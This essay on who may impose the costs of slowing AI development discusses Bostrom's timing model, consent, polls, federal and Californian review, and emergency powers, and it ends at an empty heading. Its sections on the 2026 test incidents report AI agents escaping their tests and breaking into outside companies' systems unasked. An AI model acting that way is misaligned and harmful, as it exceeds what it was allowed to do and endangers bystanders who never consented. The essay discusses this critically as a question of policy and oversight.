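A user who dislikes an AI company's rules can try a rival, but someone who has never used AI can't avoid the burdens of other people's decisions about it by switching companies. If governments or companies slow AI down to make it safer, she may wait longer for a cure she needs. If they press ahead, or if one of their safety tests goes wrong, they may put her in danger. She has agreed to neither burden, so no side in the argument about slowing down can claim that its policy leaves her alone.

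### The case for slowing down

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. They said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. Developing them would burden the public very little, because the signers aren't asking anyone to slow down yet.

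Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down immediately. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If slowing down gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models became that dangerous, he thought they could greatly reduce the risk. He had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then.

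In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Dario Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable, and proposed laws that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. As a small experiment, Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wrote that he found this offer so inadequate that he was almost speechless.

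In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risk very small would take many years. That is far longer than America's lead over China, so he wants a pause as soon as possible and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. The proposals range from two weeks per model to many years, and a burden that would be trivial for two weeks could be very heavy if it lasted for years.

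### People who would die waiting

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, so he has good reason to know how much harm a delay can do.

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Suppose AI medicine would prevent one in ten of these deaths once it arrived, and a slowdown delayed it by a year. Then 6.2 million more people would die. In a world of 8 billion people, the slowdown would still save more lives on average than it lost if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than about 1 in 1,300. If AI medicine would prevent half of all deaths, the slowdown would have to lower that chance by more than about 1 in 260.

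Someone who thinks the risk is 5%, and that a year's work would remove a fifth of it, should accept the delay in both cases, while someone who puts the total risk at 1 in 10,000 should reject it in both. People therefore disagree about slowing down largely because they disagree about how dangerous AI is and how useful the extra time would be.

A slowdown might also delay medicine by less than a year. New treatments have to go through clinical trials however capable their inventor is, and researchers could keep using existing models to look for them.

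Governments already make dying people wait for new drugs for safety reasons. Abigail Burroughs, an American student, died of cancer in 2001, aged 21, after failing to get experimental drugs that her doctor thought might help. Her father founded a group that sued for access to such drugs, but in 2007 a federal appeals court held that terminally ill patients have no constitutional right to drugs that the regulator hasn't approved. If the state may withhold a drug that exists, it is hard to see how anyone could have a right to one that nobody has invented yet, especially if inventing it quickly would endanger other people.

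But in 2018, Congress allowed some patients with life-threatening illnesses to try, without asking the regulator, drugs that have passed the first phase of human trials. This exception is reasonable because the patient is mainly risking his own life. There can't be a similar exception for AI. A dying man might gladly accept a one in ten chance of catastrophe for the sake of a cure, but he would be imposing that risk on other people too.

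### Bostrom's timing model

The most detailed argument against long delays comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to get people to take extinction risk seriously. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to launch an AI far more capable than humans. He compares the launch to risky heart surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as others have, because everyone alive today will die anyway if nothing changes.

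Bostrom counts only people who already exist, and begins by measuring their interests in expected years of life. The average person has about 40 years left. If a launch of superintelligence goes well, he assumes, everybody will have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they live, and so will live another 1,400 years on average. If it goes badly, everybody dies at once. If the only alternative is never launching, launching now with a probability *x* of killing everyone gives people an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

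Waiting is a third possibility. Safety research lowers the risk each year, but some people die before the launch. The expected years of life from launching after *t* years are

E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

The first part is the time people live while they wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. *m*₀ is the annual death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), *p*₀ is the risk of launching today, and *r* is the speed at which the risk falls. Total expected life is greatest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

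Suppose the risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth every year, which makes *r* about 0.105. The best moment is when the risk reaches 18.6%, after about eight months. From then on, waiting costs more years of life than the extra safety saves. Bostrom's results for other cases include these:

| Risk of launching today | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
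|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Wait 14.3 years | Wait 13.8 years | Wait 4.6 years |

Under the model, the best choice is to launch immediately at a 50% risk if safety research is slow. Waiting a year would lower the risk by only half a percentage point, and 1 person in 40 would die during that year.

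Bostrom then changes the assumptions. If people care 3% less about each further year into the future, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately. If, in addition, extra years matter less to people who already have many, the wait is about a year. Bostrom also finds that if safety research goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, it is often best to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it widely.

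He doesn't think these results settle what governments should do, partly because a real pause could go wrong. Work might move to less scrupulous countries or into military projects, or a temporary pause could become permanent. Pausing too early might make people unwilling to accept another pause when it was needed.

### How robust is the answer?

The model's estimate of deaths during a short delay is too high. Its constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year implies 200 million deaths a year, or about 550,000 a day, which is more than three times the 170,000 that Bostrom himself cites. Forty years is a fair estimate of the average person's remaining life, but most people's deaths are decades away. For a delay of a few years, the relevant figure is the share of people who die in those years, currently about 0.8% of the population annually.

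If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth a year, using the real death rate in the formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to nearly 11 years, or about ten if we allow for today's population getting older. The risk at launch would then be between 6% and 7% instead of 18.6%.

In the discussion below Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader recalculated the model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the same case, this change also lengthens the wait from eight months to 11 years, and still leaves people with more than a thousand expected years of life. With either change, Bostrom is still right that a permanent ban would be bad for people alive today if a safe launch could ever give them such long lives. But his finding that the best delays are usually modest depends on assumptions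 we have little reason to accept.

The model also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. Another reader asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 billionaires did. Humanity's average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours on Bostrom's figures, which would not justify any noticeable risk to the rest of us.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that people want things that counting healthy years leaves out, such as for their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he was examining one moral perspective and doesn't endorse it as the whole truth. He added that concern for others can also be a reason to hurry, since people who would wait for their children's sake may want to go faster for their parents'. This is fair, but it doesn't answer the point about the world ending, which he left for another paper.

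A company that launched a superintelligence would also be acting without the public's consent. A heart patient decides whether to have an operation, but the company would impose the risk on 8 billion people, many of whom had refused it. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds it shocking that Bostrom says nothing about this. He suspects that if you asked ordinary people what risk of dying in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, most would think the question was crazy.

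Bostrom recognises that people's interests conflict. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a launch and less time to wait for one, so he thinks that prioritising the worst-off favours speed. A woman of 80 with heart failure could reasonably complain that healthy people of 30 are making her wait. But her complaint is about medicine, which a government could improve without hurrying the most dangerous systems, by spending more on ordinary medical research and getting existing AI tools into hospitals sooner. If a slowdown is for everybody's benefit, the sick have a good claim to this kind of help in return for waiting. Bostrom agrees that better longevity medicine would make it sensible to wait longer.

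### Cheaper measures, or no slowdown at all

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, isn't sure that the benefits of a slowdown outweigh its harms. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues therefore look for measures that would be worth having even if automated AI research turned out to be harmless. They want these measures to target only work that could do serious and irreversible damage, and to keep existing AI spreading through the economy as fast as possible. They also want to avoid putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage, or creating a regulator that somebody could misuse.

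Their recommendations include more openness about how far companies have automated their research, technology for checking that rivals are keeping an agreement, and better defences against AI-driven disruption. If automated research passed a danger threshold, they would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest projects to safer ones. A patient waiting for a new drug would lose almost nothing under this plan, so it is the obvious place to start, since a heavier burden fails the necessity test if a lighter one would work as well. But if Amodei is right that self-improving AI could advance faster than our ability to control it, knowing how fast it is improving won't be enough.

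Others reject any slowdown. President Trump refused Amodei's proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. If neither government will slow down, Americans who waited longer for new medicine might get little safety in return. This is a serious objection to a slowdown in one country, but a much weaker one to seeking an agreement, because a country that slows down only when the other does gets something in return for its citizens' wait.

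The benefits of superintelligence are as speculative as an AI catastrophe. The moral argument against slowing down is that disease is certain to kill people, while a catastrophe is speculative. But nobody has observed a machine curing old age, so opponents of slowing down can't demand proof of the danger while assuming the cures will come.

### Tests that reached outsiders

Safety work can also endanger people. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test in July broke into Modal Labs as well as Hugging Face. Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Anthropic found three break-ins in its own tests, and the UK government's AI Security Institute has documented more unauthorised online actions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic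 wants everyone to take a chill pill*.

None of the companies whose systems the models entered had agreed to take part. Nobody was hurt in the OpenAI incident and the economic damage was minimal, as Amodei notes, but the next test to escape might reach a hospital's systems.

The developers didn't intend any of this, and the tests were meant to make AI safer. Bostrom's paper shows why such tests are useful. In one version of his model, the risk of a new system is unknown and periodic tests give clues about it. Testing lets people launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, which is better than choosing a date in advance. So the public has an interest in testing, but a few outsiders may bear most of the danger.

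### What medical researchers owe to bystanders

American rules for research on people mainly protect the participants. A volunteer in a vaccine trial has to consent, but the passenger beside him on the bus does not, even if he might infect her. Ethics panels have begun to take such bystanders more seriously. In 2017, one panel advised US government researchers not to infect volunteers with the Zika virus yet, partly because the volunteers might pass it to sexual partners and harm unborn children.

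The rules sometimes allow research without consent. Since 1996, American doctors have been able to test emergency treatments on patients who cannot consent, for example because they are unconscious after a car crash. However valuable the knowledge might be, the patient must have a chance of benefiting directly, and the researchers must first consult the local community and publish their plans.

AI developers could easily have met a higher standard than this. OpenAI could have asked Hugging Face for consent, which is impossible with an unconscious patient. Security firms that test a bank's defences get the bank's written permission first and usually charge for the service. A developer that wants to know whether its model can break into a real company should find one that agrees to be the target. The public value of a test can't replace consent when the tester knows whom to ask and has time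 to ask.

When a test should stay sealed, nobody knows beforehand whom an escape would affect. Suppose an unsealed test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 million in damage, and sealing it properly would cost the developer $1 million. The developer should pay for the seal even though it costs more than the expected damage of $500,000, because otherwise it would save money by putting other people at risk. At the least, it should be able to show that no reasonable amount of money would have made the test safer.

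Some danger will remain even then. Learner drivers are a better comparison than medical volunteers. They practise on public roads among people who never agreed to it, and they occasionally hurt somebody. We accept this because nobody can learn to drive entirely in a car park, the instructor has a second brake, and insurance pays the victims. AI tests need similar conditions. An independent reviewer should check that the danger to outsiders is small and that the test can't be done more safely. The developer should promptly tell anyone the test affects and pay for any damage.

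### Nobody can ask everyone

OpenAI could have asked two companies for permission, but no one can get permission from the whole world. Even if all but one person in a million agreed to the development of superintelligence, 8,000 people would refuse. More than 2 billion people are children, who couldn't give valid consent. Häggström concedes that requiring everybody's consent would amount to a blanket prohibition, which he thinks goes too far.

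This problem extends beyond AI. If every risk needed the consent of everyone exposed to it, nobody could fly a plane over a city or light a wood fire. Giving each person a veto would also let one objector delay medicine that others need. Still, most of us think it takes a stronger reason to endanger someone than to leave her without an improvement, so those who want to launch should have to make their case first.

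The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed replacing individual consent with fair shares. On his view, everyone has a right not to be put at risk, but others may override that right if the risk is part of a fair social practice that benefits the person exposed. Driving roughly qualifies, at least where most people drive and everyone relies on lorries to bring food. AI development doesn't yet qualify, because a farmer in Malawi would die with everyone else in a catastrophe but owns no shares in AI companies and exposes nobody in California to a comparable danger. To meet Hansson's condition, developers and their governments would have to guarantee her a worthwhile benefit, such as affordable access to the medicines that AI helps to invent.

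Hansson's test works less well for the risk of extinction. A fair practice can compensate people who are harmed, but after an extinction no one would be left to give or receive compensation. So the test could more easily justify a modest risk of ordinary accidents than even a small risk of killing everyone.

Häggström thinks nobody should build superintelligence until a solid majority of the world's population has voted for it. A vote treats people as equals and gives the losers a reason to accept the result. But the result can depend on who votes. In November 2016, residents of Monroe County, Florida, voted on whether to let the British company Oxitec release genetically modified mosquitoes to suppress the ones that spread dengue and Zika. About 57% of voters across the county were in favour, but in Key Haven, the neighbourhood where the trial was planned, about 65% voted against. Oxitec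 eventually released its mosquitoes elsewhere in the Florida Keys.

Key Haven's residents had a reasonable complaint, because their neighbours were volunteering them for a risk. With superintelligence, everyone who votes for the risk would also share it, which makes a majority's decision easier to accept. But the old and the sick would still tend to gain more from a yes vote than the young, and no majority is entitled to gamble with a minority's lives just because it finds the odds acceptable.

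### What polls show

Most Americans say they would accept slower AI development in return for safety. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 US adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. Keeping the rules got 80% support, and developing AI as quickly as possible got 9%.

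That autumn, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, published a survey of 2,000 US adults. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast development without much regulation. The institute had an interest in this result, but Gallup's finding points in the same direction. Both polls came before the incidents of 2026.

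Neither question mentioned what the respondent might lose, and "more slowly" sounds painless. It would be better to ask respondents whether they would accept a two-year slowdown that gave them a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from a disease that AI would otherwise have cured in time. Support would probably be lower and might vary more with age.

Even if the 80% answered honestly, their support would not justify compelling the rest. People who say yes can give up only their own chance of an early cure. The 9% who chose speed represent about 24 million adults, some of whom are very ill. Whether they should have to wait depends on how large the danger is and what the others owe them in return. A poll against a slowdown would not show that it was unjustified either, since people can have duties they would rather not perform.

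Polls do suggest that a government that slowed AI down would face less resistance than politicians may fear, and that most people don't regard the burden of a slowdown as unbearable. They are also evidence against the claim that the public is impatient for superintelligence and developers are only giving people what they want.

### People in other countries

American polls are weak evidence of what people want elsewhere. In a Pew survey of 25 countries in 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Yet the main proposals for slowing AI development are addressed to the American and Chinese governments. Nearly four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China, and most of them have no influence over either government.

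These people may bear both burdens. If two governments agreed to slow AI development, they would delay new medicine in Malawi too, and if they raced instead, an accident could kill people there. Bostrom thinks the world's poor should want superintelligence sooner because their lives are shorter and harder. But new medicine has often reached them very late. Effective HIV drug combinations became available in rich countries in 1996. At the end of 2003, only about 100,000 of the more than 4 million people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed them were taking them. For those patients, the delay in sharing the drugs mattered far more than whether they were invented a year earlier or later.

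So a rich country can't cite the deaths of poor people abroad as a reason to hurry unless it first shows that it intends to share the cures. A country that slowed AI down for the world's safety would also owe something to foreigners who had to wait, and paying for existing treatments would be a good start. It should also warn other countries when a test escapes containment and could affect them. These steps wouldn't amount to consent, but they would give people abroad a better answer than they have now to why Californian engineers and two presidents may decide how much danger they live with.

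## Who has the authority to impose these costs?

Being right about a danger doesn't entitle a person to give orders about it. Suppose a neighbour of the researcher with the safeguard-stripping method is also an AI expert, and correctly concludes that she should stop work for two years. He may argue with her and warn the hospitals. If he sees criminals copying her files, he may unplug her computer. But he may not fine her $5,000 or inspect her office every month, though a regulator with the same opinion might be entitled to do both.

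Other neighbours will have opinions too. If everyone with a good argument could enforce it, the researcher might get one order to stop and another to continue, and would have to obey whoever was stronger. John Locke thought people need governments largely because they judge their own cases badly, favouring themselves and their friends. So imposing a burden requires both a good reason and legitimate authority, meaning the right to make binding demands and not just the power to enforce them.

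### Two accounts of authority

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argues that authority exists to serve the people under it. A body normally has authority over you if you would act more in line with the reasons you already have by following its directives than by deciding for yourself. Its directives should be based on those reasons. Getting the answer right must also matter more than choosing for yourself, which rules out an authority on whom to marry. If these conditions hold, a directive replaces your own judgement. If two business partners take a dispute to an arbitrator, they can't ignore her ruling just because they still prefer their own arguments, since that would defeat the purpose of asking her.

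Raz includes moral reasons, so a regulator can have authority over a developer even if obeying costs the developer money. But his view makes authority vary from person to person. He says a government's drug safety rules may not bind an expert pharmacologist, who knows better. This is a problem for regulating AI, since many of the best experts work for the companies that need regulating. Part of the answer is that an engineer who understands her own model perfectly doesn't know what rival companies are about to release or what foreign spies have stolen, and that a common rule protects people only if the experts follow it too.

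Stephen Darwall argues that a financial expert who would manage your savings better than you do has no right to order you to save. He seems right that expertise alone entitles someone to be heard but not to be obeyed.

Thomas Christiano bases authority on equality instead. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he starts from the fact that people disagree about justice and tend to favour their own interests without noticing. Someone who imposes his view on others treats them as inferiors, even if he is right. Giving everyone an equal say avoids this, and anyone who then disobeys puts their own judgement above everyone else's. His conditions for authority include equal votes and a fair chance to organise and be heard. A majority loses its authority if it strips people of their basic liberties or their vote. Citizens choose the aims of policy, but they may leave the technical means to experts.

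Raz's test guards against incompetent rulers and Christiano's against domineering ones. A measure that ends careers or delays medicine could be misjudged or domineering, so whoever imposes it should be able to pass both tests.

### A company judging its own case

Nobody knows more about a frontier model than the company that trained it. But the companies in the two-developer example knew what testing would prevent and still did not test, because most of the benefit would have gone to other people. The public would not do better by treating such a company's decisions as binding. The public also has no say in those decisions, since a company answers to its shareholders.

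In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders describes this problem at OpenAI, where he spent three years on safety research. While the company was drafting its rules for dangerous models, a senior executive asked staff if they could imagine wanting to release a system with the highest risk rating. Saunders and others objected, and OpenAI committed not to release such systems. But the chief executive remained the main judge of whether a model was safe enough, and he could overrule his safety advisers.

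Saunders resigned over the company's decisions, so he is hardly neutral. He blames money in part, but he thinks that people who have worked for years to make something safe also struggle to think critically about how it could fail. He would therefore bring in people with no stake in the decision. He also suggests that, because the calculation may be wrong, a benefit only slightly larger than the cost can't justify putting others at significant risk, though one ten times as large perhaps could.

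In December, six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor may catch a company breaking its own standards but can't do much if those standards are too low. A company that chooses its auditor may also choose a lenient one.

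### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

A government agency doesn't profit from releasing a model, and it can act within hours. On 2 June 2026, ten days before the export order against Anthropic, President Trump told several agencies to set up a review of new models. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can do three things voluntarily:

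- ask whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model", which depends on the model's hacking ability;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners, who get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, uses a classified test to decide which models the order covers. The order gives nobody a right to sue over his decision. It also states that it is not intended to create a mandatory licence.

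The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners. Some news reports wrongly said they come before the public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long a model may be available only to partners. The government and a willing developer could therefore keep a model from the public indefinitely.

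The agencies finished the detailed framework by their August deadline, after OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House wouldn't publish the framework, although only the tests and thresholds were classified. Officials briefed a handful of companies. Most open-source developers got no preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Officials then declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

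The public also lost a source of information. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian government unit, used to publish its assessments of models. In June, officials told it to stop while agencies carried out the order, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

### Which parts need to be secret?

There is a good case for keeping the tests secret. Hickok (2026) criticises the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but accepts that an enemy who knew the tests could work out which exploits the government can't detect. A columnist writes in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* that an early look at new models could help the United States in cyber attack and defence, which any government would want to keep private.

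However, these reasons justify secrecy about how models are tested, but not about the rules. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that American export rules have long made this distinction. For example, they specified the length of encryption key that brought a product under control, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. She accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable, but wants officials to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review and the criteria for choosing partners. In August, about 100 organisations had early access, and nobody outside could tell why they had been chosen.

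Secrecy undermines the review's authority on both accounts. On Raz's view, people can't follow a rule they can't discover, so the framework can't guide a start-up that has never seen it. Outsiders also can't judge whether developers do better by deferring to the NSA. On the democratic view, voters can't hold a president responsible for standards they don't know. Hickok notes that the order doesn't require an unclassified report to Congress or give any role to the office that audits agencies for Congress.

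The NSA director also sets the standard and decides who meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres have staff with security clearances and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. But they depend on Pentagon contracts, so they would be better at resisting pressure from OpenAI than from the government.

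De Mooy would also let a developer go ahead if the government hadn't decided by the deadline, unless officials named a legal power to restrict the model and gave their reasons. American drug regulation has a similar rule. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after filing its plans unless the regulator orders a hold, which it must explain in writing. The deadline pushes officials to act quickly without forcing them to approve anything dangerous.

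### Is the review really voluntary?

If developers can freely refuse the review, it needs little authority, because anyone may make a request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that they can't freely refuse. After seeing what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 when the government asked, and launched it widely only after officials gave what Axios called the green light. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the programme as involuntary licensing. In JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), Congressman Don Beyer made nearly the opposite complaint, that the order still lets companies decide on releases.

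Both complaints can be right. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may be afraid to refuse the review, while a reckless one can legally refuse it. The review could therefore burden cautious developers most and miss the model that most needs checking.

Most of the evidence of pressure comes from June, before the framework existed, and officials may have behaved better since. But while the framework stays secret, the public cannot know whether they have, and the government is using much of the power of a licensing authority after denying that it has one.

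### What California publishes

California's SB 53 makes developers disclose far more. Besides protecting some staff who report dangers, it requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. When releasing a new model, the developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and describe outside evaluators' role in them. The developer must report a critical incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It may remove details from what it publishes to protect security or trade secrets, but it must generally explain what kind of material it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years.

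| | Review under Executive Order 14409 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the rules | Federal agencies, with developers | An elected legislature and governor |
| What brings a model under them | A secret test of hacking ability | Training with more than 10^26 operations |
| What the public can read | The order, but not the framework | The law, developers' frameworks and summaries of their assessments |
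| What officials receive | Up to 30 days' access to the model | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments |
| Penalty in the rules themselves | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the law relies on developers to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence because they have most of the expertise. It also empowers public bodies to check developers' claims. The evidence should also help legislators write better rules later.

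SB 53 still leaves some safety decisions to the companies it regulates. California can fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the law doesn't set a minimum level of safety or let officials stop a release. Because the computing threshold is published, a developer can also stay just below it, especially as training methods become more efficient. The NSA's test of what a model can do is harder to avoid this way. A good federal law could combine such a test with California's published duties.

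### Why not leave it to the legislature?

A legislature has the best democratic claim to decide who bears the burdens of AI safety, but it often decides slowly. California's governor vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders in Congress have lobbied against a special panel on AI because they want to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

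Lau and colleagues also mention an exit poll from November in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. That gives the new Congress a mandate to act, but people who voted against a data centre weren't necessarily endorsing any particular safety test. Americans also don't have an equal say in Congress, since each state has two senators and California has more than 60 times as many people as Wyoming.

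Legislators may also lack the knowledge to write good rules. Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. A new House caucus on AI plans to respond quickly to incidents by drawing on its members' contacts in government, intelligence and industry, but the industry contacts will often have a stake in how it responds.

Congress can decide how much delay or expense people should accept for a given amount of safety, and what compensation they should get, without knowing which test scores indicate danger. It can give an agency the power to set technical thresholds and change them as models improve. The agency would publish its reasons, and courts would check that it stayed within its powers. This arrangement follows Christiano's division between aims and means. It would also give officials a power to compel that, according to Just Security, a president can't create without a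 statute.

### Burdens first, reasons later

Even a well-drafted law can't provide for a hearing while an AI system is attacking hospitals. American courts have long accepted that officials sometimes have to act before holding one. In a 1908 case, Chicago's health inspectors had ordered a warehouse to hand over 47 barrels of poultry that they said was rotten. The Supreme Court held that the city could destroy such food without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards and recover its value if the food was sound. The owner argued, reasonably, that the poultry could have stayed in cold storage until a hearing.

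Officials should therefore act before a hearing only if waiting would be dangerous. Suppose they see a 1 in 20 chance that criminals will use a new model to attack hospitals this month, killing 400 people. That is 20 expected deaths over 30 days. If a hearing takes ten days, waiting for it would mean about seven expected deaths, valued at about $95 million using the official value of a life. Suspending the model until the hearing would cost its users $5 million a day, or $50 million in total, so the officials should suspend it.

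Suppose the evidence at the hearing lowers the estimated chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000. Another month's suspension would then cost users $150 million and prevent less than $6 million worth of harm, so keeping the order in force on the eleventh day would be indefensible, even though it was right on the first.

Emergency orders need an expiry date because officials rarely give up a power without one. In 1979, Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran, and later presidents kept renewing it for more than 45 years. The June order against Anthropic lasted less than three weeks, but the Commerce Department chose when to end it. The public could read the order only because Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it four days later. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the department had used a tool that lets it notify a single company confidentially.

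Later review also does little good if officials control the evidence. In 1942, the US government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, from their homes on the West Coast. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Fred Korematsu, who had refused to leave, without learning that government lawyers had suppressed reports contradicting the military's claims. A judge overturned his conviction in 1983 after researchers found the documents. In 1988, Congress voted to pay each survivor $20,000.

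A judge with a security clearance should therefore see the whole file within days. The courts in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon disagreed about whether a company must get a chance to respond before officials act, but in a real emergency a prompt chance afterwards should be enough. The Center for American Progress, which criticized Trump's methods, would still let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. One reasonable version would let officials restrict a model for seven days on their own authority and for another 30 if a judge agrees. After that, they would have to use the ordinary licensing or safety laws. If their evidence was poor when they acted, the government should pay for the losses the restriction caused.

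### If anyone could destroy a city

Time limits work for emergencies that end, but Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes one that might not. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but someone may one day draw a black ball, an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and a large industry, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered how to make an equally powerful bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

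His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If research continues, somebody may discover a cheap and easy means of mass destruction.
2. Among billions of people, a few will want to use it.
3. Nobody can make the world forget a discovery once it has spread.
4. Ordinary policing catches most murderers only after they have killed.
5. Civilisation would therefore survive such a discovery only if states could stop nearly every attack in advance.

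If one person in a million wanted to use the bomb, there would be 8,000 attackers. Stopping 99% of them would leave 80, and stopping 99.9% would leave eight. Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings, and officers watch anything suspicious. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of global GDP.

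He doesn't recommend building the system now, and says it could enable tyranny. But he thinks it may be worth developing the means to switch on much stronger surveillance quickly. If his easy bomb really existed, that conclusion would be hard to reject. Eight destroyed cities a year would be worse than almost any loss of privacy, so the lesser-evil justification would apply.

The usual objection to universal surveillance is that the people running it may be more dangerous than the people they watch. Governments murdered tens of millions of their own people in the twentieth century, far more than terrorists did. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose surveillance lowers the annual chance of a catastrophic attack from 0.5% to 0.1%, and adds a 0.2% annual chance that somebody uses it to establish a permanent dictatorship. Over 50 years, the risk of an attack falls from 22% to 5%, and the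 risk of dictatorship is about 10%. The system looks worthwhile if a permanent dictatorship is as bad as an attack, but not if it is twice as bad. It could be, because survivors of an attack might rebuild.

Universal surveillance also threatens any authority the government had when introducing it. Equal votes mean little if officials can listen to every opposition meeting, so a majority that approved such a system could be giving up the means to reverse its decision. People would also have no safe way to find out whether the government still served them and so met Raz's condition.

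A state should therefore choose narrower targets for surveillance. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and inspectors can monitor the few data centres large enough to train a frontier model. These measures burden a few businesses instead of monitoring every household. They would not stop a bomb that could be made from glass and a battery, but they are preferable while the most dangerous technologies still need unusual equipment. The case for wider surveillance would be much stronger if specialists could show that someone had found a way to do without that equipment.

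### Burdens on people who can't vote

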